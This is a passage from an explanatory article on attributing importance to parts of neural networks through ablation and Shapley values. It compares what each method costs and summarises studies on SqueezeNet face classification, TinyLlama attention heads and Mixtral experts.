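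In one of their experiments, class sizes visibly distort the score. They trained SqueezeNet to tell men from women in photographs of faces, with a test set split 40 to 60 between the two classes. As they removed filters, accuracy fell sharply from 60% to 40%. A badly damaged network probably gives the same answer for every face, so it is right 60% or 40% of the time depending on which answer it gives. A filter that switches it from one answer to the other would gain or lose 20 points of credit without helping the network tell the faces apart. With equal class weights, both constant answers score 50%, so switching between them doesn't change the score.

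They also scored the SqueezeNet filters on a set of faces with equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on this set from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Accuracy on the original data fell only slightly, and the same filters might not have looked harmful if they had been scored on the original test set.

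Additivity also lets researchers calculate a value for each part of an output. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues calculated values for every moment of a signal that a network produced. One neuron with very faint activity contributed a lot because later steps amplified its activity. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, calculated values for every pixel of faces that a network generated, then grouped the filters by what they contributed to. Removing the group for teeth turned open smiles into closed ones.

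### What the alternatives cost

The number of ablated networks that an experimenter has to test grows very differently from one method to another:

| Method | Networks to test, $N$ units | 20 units | 704 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablations | $N$ | 20 | 704 |
| Single ablations and all pairs | $N(N+1)/2$ | 210 | 248,160 |
| Greedy removal of all units | $N(N+1)/2$ | 210 | 248,160 |
| Shapley values from 1,000 orders | up to $1{,}000N$ | 20,000 | 704,000 |
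| All combinations | $2^N$ | 1,048,576 | about $10^{212}$ |

The first hidden layer of the digit network has only 20 units, few enough for the exact calculation in the last row. Someone could calculate their exact Shapley values by running the test images through this very small network a million times, then compare unit 12's value with its 44.5-point drop.

Greedy removal, which Zhou and colleagues used to find the few units that some classes depend on, silences the unit whose removal does the most damage at each step. In the three-unit network, it would remove unit 3 first. Neither of the other units would then seem to matter by itself, and the method would credit all 60 points to whichever it removes last. It can usually stop before removing every unit, so it can take much less computation than the table shows.

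Pairwise tests find units 1 and 2 but miss larger groups. If any one of three units is enough to keep 60 points, each has a Shapley value of 20, but an approximation that stops at pairs gives each zero. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation to rank all 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, on 500 school mathematics problems. The most important heads were mainly in layers 8 to 16 of 22. Missing some interactions might change the rank of a single head without changing that overall pattern.

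Ablating a group takes one test per group, provided that the experimenter knows which units belong together. Ghosh, Béna and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks*, formed groups by ranking the units of small networks by how they combine two kinds of sensory signal, then silenced more and more units from the top or the bottom of the ranking. An analysis that calculated each unit's contribution from combinations of ablations gave similar results, so group ablation would have been enough in those networks. Conditional co-ablation, which measures how much an attention head matters once others are silenced, is a compromise for finding backup heads.

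### Shapley values for large models

Recent work mostly makes the calculation practical by choosing fewer, larger players. Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each. An expert is a block of neurons, and a routing network sends each word to two experts per layer. With the 256 experts as players and 1,000 sampled orders, the calculation took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

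The researchers calculated the values on short tests of arithmetic, language recognition and knowledge of capital cities, then checked the arithmetic values on a separate set of word problems, where the model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one of the highest-ranked experts. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking therefore carried over to harder problems, although the original tests were small. The addition test, for example, had only 30 sums.

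One expert in an early layer stood out on every test, and removing it alone lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%. Single ablation would have found that expert in a tiny fraction of the nine days that the Shapley values took. Shapley values are more useful for the low-ranked experts, because the accuracy lost by removing each one alone may be too small to interpret. Dixit and colleagues note that even Shapley values can't show which of these experts overlap, and suggest analysing pairs.

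*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses the fewest players. It divides an attention head's importance among the head's three inputs, which determine what the head looks for, where it finds it and what it copies. Three players have only eight combinations, so the Shapley values can be computed exactly. The method replaces ablated inputs with values from a contrasting prompt.

Another approach is to set up a separate game for each layer. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) does this for networks that learn a function for each connection. The neurons of one layer are the players and the other layers stay intact, so there are fewer players and neurons share credit only with others in the same layer. Ghorbani and Zou had already objected to treating a layer in isolation, because it leaves out interactions with neurons elsewhere. If a later layer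 can make up for the loss of a neuron, the neuron's value will be too low, just as in a single ablation. Layer-by-layer values are therefore better for comparing duplicates within a layer than for finding backups in later ones.
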